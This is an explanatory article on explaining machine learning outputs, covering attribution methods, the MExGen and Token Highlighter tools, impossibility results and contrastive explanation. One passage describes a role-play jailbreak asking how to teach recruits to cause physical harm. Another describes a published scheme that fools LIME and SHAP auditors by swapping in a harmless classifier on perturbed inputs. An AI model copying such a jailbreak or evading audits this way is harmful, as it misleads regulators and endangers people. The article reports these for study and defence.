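# Input attribution, contrastive explanation and mechanistic explanation of machine learning models

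## What there is to explain in a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for making the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. Much of the work concerns single outputs, such as why a bank's model rejected a loan application or why a language model left a paragraph of a report out of its summary. There are at least three ways to answer such questions. Input attribution identifies which parts of the input the output depended on. Contrastive explanation gives the reason the model produced this output rather than another. Mechanistic explanation describes the computation inside the model that produced the output.

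### Function and implementation

A model's input-output function maps every possible input to the output the model returns for it, regardless of how the model computes that output. The model's implementation is the particular numbers stored in it and the steps that turn an input into an output.

Most current models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is a number the network computes while processing an input, such as the output of one unit, so activations change with the input.

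Suppose a scorer receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and returns the larger as its score. It accepts when the score is at least 2 and rejects otherwise. On the input (3, 1), the score is 3 and the scorer accepts. Here are two networks that could compute this score.

- Network A computes h = ReLU(x1 − x2) and outputs h + x2.
- Network B computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and outputs half of (x1 + x2 + h1 + h2).

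Both networks compute max(x1, x2) on every input. In Network A, if x1 is larger than x2, then h = x1 − x2, and adding x2 gives x1. Otherwise, h is zero and the output is x2. In Network B, at most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, and their sum is the distance |x1 − x2|. The output is therefore the midpoint of the two inputs plus half the distance between them, which is the larger input. A few inputs show how the two networks produce the same score with different activations.

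| Input | Network A: h | Network B: h1, h2 | Score from both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2, 0 | 3 | accept |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0, 2 | 3 | accept |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | reject |
| (−1, −4) | 3 | 3, 0 | −1 | reject |

*Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (Hertrich, Basu and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula of Network A to illustrate how a network computes a function, and *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) uses the formula of Network B as a building block in a proof. Their versions are slightly larger, with three and four hidden units, because the inputs in a strictly layered network must pass through rectifiers to reach the output.

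### One function, many implementations

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, even if their implementations differ. They construct such a pair, in which the inner stages of the two networks compute different values whenever the first input is below 1. A final rectifier sets both results to zero in that region, so the outputs are still equal.

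Every ReLU network has equivalents of this sort. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes two changes that always preserve the function. The first reorders the units within a layer, keeping each unit's connections attached to it. The second multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. In Network A, for instance, h could become ReLU(2x1 − 2x2) and the output could become h/2 + x2. On (3, 1) the hidden activation is now 4 instead of 2 and the score is still 3, so the function does not determine even the size of an activation.

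The rescaling works because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for any positive c. It fails for nonlinear functions without that property, such as the sigmoid and tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. In networks that use tanh, however, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights does not change the output. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) covers this case along with the other two. Networks with different architectures can also be equivalent, as networks A and B are, although one has a single hidden unit and the other has two.

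It is harder to say how much this freedom matters in trained networks. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can reach either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on the initial weights. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the possibilities exactly for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix, W1, and the result by another, W2. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 by QW1 and W2 by W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged on every input but can change the hidden activations a great deal. For a task that links items to places in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that solve the task perfectly and whose hidden activations form the outline of an elephant when plotted.

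Their results also limit how much implementations can vary. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data alone determine how similar the hidden activations for any two inputs are, although the activations can still be rotated or reflected. Networks whose outputs are robust to noise in the weights must also use hidden activations that reflect the task. Linear networks are a drastic simplification, but simulations with nonlinear ones suggested the same. So training probably narrows the range of implementations found in practice, without reducing it to one.

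An implementation is a finite list of numbers and operations, and in one sense that list already explains every output. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Explaining Explanations* and show why the list is not much help. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. Anyone can follow the full listing for Network A, which takes one line, but the full listing for ResNet is too long to read. Gilpin and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by its completeness (how accurately it describes the operation of the system, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in more situations) and its interpretability (whether a person can understand it), and they hold that it is difficult to achieve both at once.

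### When the output is text

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into output probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 would give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

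The scorer returns one number, but a language model returns a sequence, so it is less obvious what an explanation should explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several candidates: the logits of individual tokens, the probability of the whole sequence, or an aggregate measure such as whether the answer is correct. The choice matters because the part of a prompt that made one word likely may not be the part that made the whole answer likely.

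The gradient of an output with respect to an input is a list of rates, one for each number in the input. Each rate is how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly. For a linear score such as 4u + v, the gradient is (4, 1), the same as the coefficients, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe gradients as the natural counterpart of coefficients for a deep network. Text cannot change in small steps, since no word is halfway between "cat" and "dog", so methods for language models take gradients with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the weights, so computing it counts as access to the model's internals, even though the gradient itself depends only on the input-output function.

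### Three kinds of explanation

Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, classify explanations of language models in two ways at once. Their paper, from November 2025, presents an open-source Python toolkit from IBM Research that explains a model's response in terms of the prompt. One half of the classification is the access an explanation needs. A black-box explanation needs only the ability to send inputs and see outputs, while a white-box explanation also needs something from inside the model, such as gradients. The other half is the nature of the explanation, and here they name three kinds:

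- Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output.
- Contrastive explanation tells why the model gave one output rather than a specified alternative, which philosophers and computer scientists call the foil.
- Mechanistic explanation accounts for an output by the internal parts of the model, what they do and how they are connected.

Wei and colleagues write that input attribution and contrastive explanation may be black-box or white-box, but mechanistic explanation requires access to the model's internals. The toolkit covers three of the possible combinations: a black-box attribution method that alters parts of the prompt and measures the effect on the response, a white-box attribution method that uses gradients, and a black-box contrastive method that searches for a slightly changed prompt with a different response. It has no mechanistic method because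 Wei and colleagues chose to explain outputs in terms of inputs.

The paper states the claim about access without arguing for it. One might believe it because no query to the scorer could reveal whether network A or network B is running. The claim also matters in practice. Companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface often withhold its gradients and everything else inside it, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes attribution as the primary tool that remains then.

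Wei and colleagues also place their methods on two older scales. An explanation is local if it concerns the output for one input, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour in general. "The score never falls when an input rises" is a global statement about the scorer, while an account of why (3, 1) received a 3 is local. An explanation is post hoc if a separate procedure produces it for an existing model. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. The toolkit's explanations are local and post hoc. Mechanistic explanation fits the local–global scale less neatly. Network A's hidden unit computes the same function for all inputs, so a description of that function is global, but applying it to (3, 1) helps to explain one output.

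Other works divide the field differently, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that research on language has no agreed taxonomy. It sorts methods largely by technique: methods that read attention weights (the numbers by which a language model weighs tokens against one another), gradient-based attribution, feature attribution and explanation by examples. This is useful for someone choosing software, but it separates gradient-based attribution from feature attribution, although both assign scores to the input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field into local, global and mechanistic work, which mixes the scope of an explanation with its subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts behavioural and attributional methods, which treat the model as a black box, with mechanistic work, which it compares to decompiling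 a program into readable code. Gradient-based attribution would be white-box under the definition Wei and colleagues use, so the two works use "black box" in slightly different senses. The threefold division in *ICX360* has the advantage of sorting explanations by what the person who asked learns from them.

### The three questions put to the scorer

The scorer received (3, 1), returned 3 and accepted. An input attribution describes how much x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 each contributed to the output of 3, compared with a reference input such as (0, 0).

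The contrastive question needs a foil, and the natural one is rejection, so the question is why the scorer accepted rather than rejected. A different foil gives a different question. For example, an explanation of why the score was 3 rather than 5 need not involve the threshold of 2.

The mechanistic question is what internal steps the network took to compute 3, including what its hidden units did. A person who has seen only inputs and scores can ask the attribution and contrastive questions about "the scorer", but to ask the mechanistic question they would first have to say whether they mean Network A or Network B.

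## Input attribution: which parts of the input mattered

An input attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a model, an input and a baseline and returns such a list. The baseline is a reference input, or a collection of them, to which the method compares the actual input. Most methods need one because how much x1 = 3 contributed depends on what x1 would have been otherwise. For example, the scorer, which returns the larger of its two inputs, returns 0 on the baseline (0, 0) and 3 on the input (3, 1), so there is a difference of 3 to explain.

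### The main methods

Leave-one-out resets one input to its baseline value, keeps the rest, and records how far the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline value)

Resetting x1 turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), which scores 1, so x1 gets 3 − 1 = 2. Resetting x2 gives (3, 0), which still scores 3, so x2 gets 0.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output rises at each step. The rise depends on the order of switching, so an input's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For d inputs,

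aᵢ = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

Here the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If x1 is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 3, and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 is added first, it adds 1, and x1 adds the remaining 2. The averages are 2.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, which sum to 3, the full difference from the baseline. A method is called complete if its scores always sum to this difference. The best-known attribution method of this type is SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017.

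LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input. It makes many perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and looks for the linear formula g that best predicts the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity to minimise as

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

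The sum runs over the perturbed copies x′. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated formulas. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores. SHAP fits the same scheme but derives π and Ω from game theory, whereas LIME chooses them by rules of thumb.

The choice of weights matters even for the scorer. Switching each input on or off gives four cases, (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), with scores 0, 3, 1 and 3. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit is 0.25 + 2.5·z1 + 0.5·z2, where z1 and z2 are 1 for the actual value and 0 for the baseline. The coefficients of z1 and z2 are the Shapley values. If (0, 0), the case furthest from the original, gets no weight, the best fit becomes 1 + 2·z1 + 0·z2, and the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores.

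Gradient times input multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (3, 1), a small change in x1 changes the score by the same amount, and a small change in x2 doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and the attribution scores are (3, 0). Gradient times input can be badly wrong on a curved function because it uses the slope at the input for the whole distance from zero. For example, the slope of t² at t = 3 is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, but the function rises by only 9 between t = 0 and t = 3.

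Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The average slope of t² between 0 and 3 is 3, so the method returns the correct 9. The method is complete for any function that is smooth enough along the line. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), x1 is always the larger input, so the gradient is (1, 0) along the whole line and the scores are again (3, 0).

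| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 2 | fall in output if this input alone returns to baseline |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | average rise over all orders of adding the inputs |
| LIME, equal weights | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | coefficient in the best linear fit to the perturbed cases |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | 3 | slope at the input, extended back to zero |
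| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0 | 3 | accumulated slope as all inputs grow from the baseline together |

### Why the scores disagree

All five methods rank x1 above x2, and each would give the same scores for Network A as for Network B. They disagree about how much credit x2 deserves because the two inputs interact. Alone, x1 raises the score by 3 and x2 raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 3 rather than 4. Leave-one-out subtracts the missing 1 from each input's credit, Shapley values subtract half from each, and integrated gradients here subtract all of it from x2. The overlap is a property of the pair, so a list with one number per input can't show it separately.

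So none of these answers is simply wrong. Someone who wants to know what would happen without x2 should use leave-one-out, which shows that the score would not change. Someone who wants to divide the full 3 points between the inputs has reason to give x2 some credit, since it would have earned a point if x1 had been absent. Gradients suit someone deciding which input to change slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a case where SHAP and integrated gradients differ, taken from Sundararajan and Najmi, who say it is unclear which is correct. The scorer example suggests that there may be no correct answer until someone specifies the question.

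That defence requires the user to know which question a method answers, and a method that answers a different question from the user's can mislead. On the input (3, 3), leave-one-out gives both inputs 0, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and a reader could conclude that the score depended on neither. Shapley values give each input 1.5. Leave-one-out can mislead in the same way when a document states a fact twice, since deleting either sentence leaves the fact in place.

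The choice of baseline also changes the attributions. With a baseline of (2, 2), an input that just reaches the acceptance threshold, every method in the table that uses a baseline gives (1, 0). With a baseline of (0, 2), Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (1.5, −0.5). Here x2 counts against the score because it falls from 2 in the baseline to 1 in the input. Sometimes the question implies a baseline, as the threshold does here, but often it doesn't. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with one that set every feature to its minimum. They saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

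### From numbers to generated text

Leave-one-out subtracts one output from another, which doesn't work when the outputs are text, such as summaries. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with MExGen, the perturbation method in the ICX360 toolkit. When a language model summarises a text or answers questions about it, MExGen scores the parts of that text. It first needs a scalarizer, a function that turns a text output into a number.

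If the model's output probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log probability of the original output:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original output, and x is any version of the prompt. The model computes how likely it would have been to write the same tokens given x, without generating new text. Suppose a two-token answer has probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 given the full document, and deleting one sentence cuts the first to 0.1 but leaves the second unchanged. The average log probability drops from about −0.46 to −1.26, so leave-one-out gives that sentence a score of 0.80.

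Many commercial models return only text, so MExGen measures how similar the model's response to the changed prompt is to its original response. One measure uses BERTScore, which represents the tokens of both texts as lists of numbers and matches them by similarity. Another uses a separate model to check whether one response logically follows from the other. These measures are only rough substitutes for log probabilities. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained summaries from DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the BERTScore rankings of input parts had a correlation of 0.58 with the log-probability rankings, and no other text-only measure did better.

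Cost is the other obstacle. Exact Shapley values require a run of the model for every subset of the parts, which for an article of 20 sentences means over a million runs. MExGen uses algorithms whose cost grows in proportion to the number of parts:

- Leave-one-out deletes each part once.
- L-SHAP, a local version of Shapley values, considers only subsets of nearby parts. For the smaller models in the tests, that meant two parts on either side, with at most two of these neighbours deleted at a time.
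- C-LIME, a constrained version of LIME, deletes at most two or three parts at once and uses about 5 or 10 altered prompts per part. Standard LIME uses thousands by default, however short the text.

MExGen also works from coarse to fine. It scores whole sentences, splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and scores the resulting mixture again. If each of the 20 sentences contains five phrases, scoring all 100 phrases at 10 prompts each takes 1,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 200 runs, and splitting the top three leaves 32 parts, which take another 320. The total of 520 is about half as many runs, and the reduction grows with the length of the article. However, an important phrase inside a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score.

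### Tests of MExGen

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the output depended on. To measure it, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the parts of each input by score per token, deleted them starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how far the scalarized output fell. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall steeply after a few deletions. They summarized the results as the area under the perturbation curve, which tracks this fall until 20% of the tokens are deleted, and a larger area indicates a more faithful ranking.

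The experiments used news articles from the summarisation datasets XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and Wikipedia paragraphs with questions from SQuAD. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long texts. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the scalarizer differs between models.

| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
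| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

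All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. (The preprint, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), reported 14.7 against 10.7 for DistilBART on XSUM.) Plain leave-one-out is never more than 2.5 points behind the best version, so the more elaborate algorithms probably account for little of the advantage. PartitionSHAP also divides the text in its own way, so the comparison mixes the effects of the division and the algorithm. In a cleaner comparison, again with DistilBART on XSUM, standard LIME used the same parts as C-LIME and at least as many runs, and C-LIME was clearly more faithful.

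The test also favours methods of this kind because it works by deleting a few parts of the input and measuring how the output changes, which is nearly how MExGen computes its scores. PartitionSHAP deletes larger groups, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest may be why it outperforms MExGen on some curves once more of the text is deleted.

They also asked language models to rank the parts of the input that mattered most for their own summaries. On XSUM, Granite-3.3-8B's rankings scored 9.5, against 18.9 for C-LIME with log probabilities. With a text-only scalarizer the gap was smaller, 12.4 against 15.4. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, it was 13.5 against 14.1 on CNN/Daily Mail. Models have improved a lot since, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current one would rank its own inputs.

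At a large technology company, 88 machine learning practitioners compared explanations that highlighted in colour the text that mattered to DistilBART's summaries. When asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the one computed with BERTScore and 35% the one computed with log probabilities. They also preferred the BERTScore explanation, by 64% to 31%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss.

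This claim goes further than the evidence supports, because the study measured participants' perceptions, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The participants saw an article, a summary and some highlighting, and could not check what the model had depended on. They may have favoured highlights that resembled the summary. In the automated tests, log probabilities did well whichever scalarizer was used to measure the result, and the researchers recommend using them whenever they are available.

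### Token Highlighter

The white-box attribution method in ICX360 is Token Highlighter. Wei and colleagues describe how it works. The software computes the log probability of a response given the prompt, takes the gradient of that number with respect to each token's embedding, and uses the length of the gradient as the token's score:

aᵢ = ‖∂ log p(response | prompt) / ∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The software scores a phrase or sentence by averaging over its tokens. Token Highlighter works up from tokens, unlike MExGen, which starts with sentences and works down to words.

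Input attribution can also be applied to a response the model didn't give. Wei and colleagues use the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to talk a model into breaking its rules. The prompt casts the model as a warrior who trains recruits, then asks how to teach them to cause physical harm. They score the prompt against a made-up response, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The request itself receives the highest score, 0.190, which means the model's willingness to comply was most sensitive to that part of the prompt. The two sentences that set up the role-play receive 0.152 and 0.136.

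Computing a gradient requires no deletions or repeated runs, but the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Its length is also never negative, so it cannot show whether a token made the response more or less likely. For the scorer, the same method gives (1, 0), which means that the scorer's output was sensitive to x1 and not to x2, but doesn't show whether increasing x1 would raise or lower that output.

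### When a model reads its own output

When a language model predicts a token, its input includes the tokens it has already written. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone decides how to treat those tokens. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" can rightly receive a high score because it helped the model predict "noir", but a person who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from is looking for "black".

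Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" that specifies five things: the number it explains, what it holds fixed, which part of the output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive a score. Ignoring the last leads to what he calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and an attribution over everything the model had read gives most of the weight to the summary's own earlier words. This attribution explains only the next word given the words before it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the source document played no part. To find out what in the document led to the invention, we have to hold the earlier words fixed and score the document alone.

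Nguyen ran integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 factual questions. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to a marker at the start of the text that carries no content. When he prevented the model's own tokens from receiving attribution, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

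The choice of which number to explain had an effect of similar size. Explaining a token's logit, its probability and its log probability produced rankings of prompt tokens with pairwise correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, even though probability and log probability always rise and fall together. The evidence covers one method and short answers, but the point about eligibility holds for any model that reads its own output.

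Nguyen also tested whether the rankings were faithful. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens first lowered the model's score more than deleting tokens in random order for 91% of the answer tokens. Revealing the highest-scoring tokens first did better than random order for 78%. Random order is a weak baseline, and OLMoE is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, but the attribution scores clearly carried information about what the model used.

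They did so even though integrated gradients were not complete on this model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a small change in the input can abruptly switch which ones it uses. Gradients don't capture these jumps. The scorer's decision jumps in the same way. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so integrated gradients give (0, 0) even though the decision changed between the baseline and the input. In OLMoE, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should have accounted for was 47% with 200 steps along the line. It fell to 17% when Nguyen froze the choice of sub-networks. The gap was at most weakly related to how well a ranking did in the deletion and insertion tests, so completeness is a poor guide to faithfulness here.

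### Impossibility results

People often read more into attribution scores than the definitions support. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. This kind of inference is risky. For the scorer, integrated gradients give x2 a score of 0 at (3, 1), yet raising x2 to 5 raises the output to 5. Inferring an effect from a positive score is also risky, because the Shapley value of x2 is 0.5 but raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 doesn't change the output.

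Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user gets the two kinds of model right, taken over the worst model of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

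specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves equality, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

An example with a single input shows why. Take x = 3 and a baseline of 0. The first model returns x, and the second returns 2x up to x = 2 and 6 − x beyond that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 3. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Completeness ties the score to the model's output at a distant baseline, and a flexible model can behave in any way between the baseline and the input. The proof builds such pairs for any local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart.

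This is a worst-case result, and attribution might work better on trained networks than on the pairs in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attribution scores predicted the effect of varying a single feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

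They propose querying the model about the change of interest. For a reasonably smooth model, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect from any of 10 pixels over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Another response is to drop one of the theorem's conditions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) proposes an attribution method that is deliberately not complete, partly because of this theorem. Nguyen notes that the theorem also doesn't apply to integrated gradients on OLMoE, because they are not complete there. This is a weak defence, because a method can fall outside an impossibility theorem and still be unreliable.

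The theorem is less of a problem for MExGen's leave-one-out, which is not complete and scores parts that are either present or absent, whereas the theorem concerns inputs that can take many values. The score for a sentence also directly measures how the model's output changes when that sentence is removed, so anyone who uses it only to answer that question is already following the advice to query the model.

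Strongly correlated features raise a different difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. The result matters mainly to people who want to learn about the data from a model's attributions, since an equally good model could have relied on other features. It matters less for explaining one output of one model.

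### Manipulation

Perturbation methods run a model on inputs that nobody would normally submit, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier but has to let regulators query it. The company trains a detector to tell real inputs from perturbed ones, and uses the discriminatory classifier on inputs that look real and a harmless one on inputs that look perturbed. Real applicants then face discrimination, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless classifier.

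Slack and colleagues built such systems for three datasets, which covered criminal defendants, crime rates in American communities, and German loan applicants. The discriminatory classifiers used only race or gender. Slack and colleagues report that, with the wrapper in place, standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case. The scores correctly described the system's behaviour on the perturbed inputs, which differed from its behaviour on data about real people.

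Monteiro Paes and colleagues recognise that developers could steer explanations to hide bad behaviour, and suggest that an independent party should choose the perturbations and be allowed many queries. This would stop a developer from picking convenient perturbations, but it would not stop the attack of Slack and colleagues, who assume an independent regulator from the start. More queries of the same kind would only reach the harmless classifier more often. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a technical defence. The attack depends on detecting perturbed inputs, so an auditor's best chance is to use ones that look real. This is probably easier when dropping a sentence from a news article than when adding random noise to every field of a loan application.

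## Contrastive explanation: why this output rather than another

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact (the output the model gave) and Q is the foil (the alternative). It compares two outputs, unlike input attribution, which compares the actual input with a baseline. The idea comes from philosophers who asked why people explain an event by mentioning so few of its causes.

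### What a good answer must cite

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton starts from the view that we explain something by giving its cause. But most events have many causes, and people want to hear only some of them. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A local farmer may explain it by the drought, and a World Health Organization official by the government's failure to store food. Both are causes, but the drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

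Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he got paresis and Jones didn't. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but does not explain the contrast.

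David Lewis had proposed a different test, which asks for a cause of P that would not have caused Q if Q had happened. He explained that he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice. Lipton therefore looks for an actual difference between the two cases.

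Miller (2018), in a paper also called *Contrastive Explanation*, turns the rule into a formal definition using structural causal models, which consist of variables and functions that compute some variables from others. One of his examples is a toy classifier that identifies insects and spiders by matching their features to a table.

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
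| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

In Miller's definition, a contrastive cause is a pair of settings for the same variables, one actual and one hypothetical. It has to meet five conditions:

- The actual setting is part of a cause of P.
- Q is false.
- The hypothetical setting would be part of a cause of Q in some situation the model allows.
- The two settings have no value in common.
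- No larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

All five features are causes of the label "bee", because the classifier would not output "bee" if any of them changed. Only the stinger and the wings explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly". Changing both to a fly's values yields "fly", while changing only one yields "unknown", because no row of the table matches. Miller adds that an explanation should contain only what the person asking doesn't already know.

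The example also helps answer the philosopher Temple's 1988 objection that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?" Someone who knows only that the animal in the image has four wings can explain why the classifier labelled it "bee" rather than "fly", even though they can't explain why it labelled it "bee".

The same reasoning applies to the scorer, which accepts when its larger input is at least 2. It accepted (3, 1) rather than rejecting it because x1 was 3 rather than below 2. x2 is not part of the explanation because it could still have been 1 if the scorer had rejected the input.

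Miller distinguishes foils, which are alternatives that did not happen, from surrogates, which happened in another case. The question "Why did the classifier call this image a bee and that one a fly?" contrasts an output with a surrogate. So does asking why an updated model gives a different answer from the old one, though the explanation there may be a change in the model's functions rather than in the input.

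Lipton admits that his rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell. He remarks that we would ideally compare a case with itself as it would have been without the effect, which nobody can observe. We can get close to this with a machine learning model by running it again on a changed input. Miller's definition assumes that the explainer knows the causal model. A language model's causal model is far too large to read, so practical methods rely on rerunning the model with changed inputs or on gradients.

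### Scoring the input against a foil

Two different methods are called contrastive explanation. One scores each part of the input by how far it favoured the model's output P over an alternative Q, and the other searches for a small change to the input that would have made the model give Q. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, call only the scoring method contrastive and the search counterfactual. Wei and colleagues use "contrastive" for the search. The clearest names are contrastive attribution for the scores and counterfactual explanation for the changed input.

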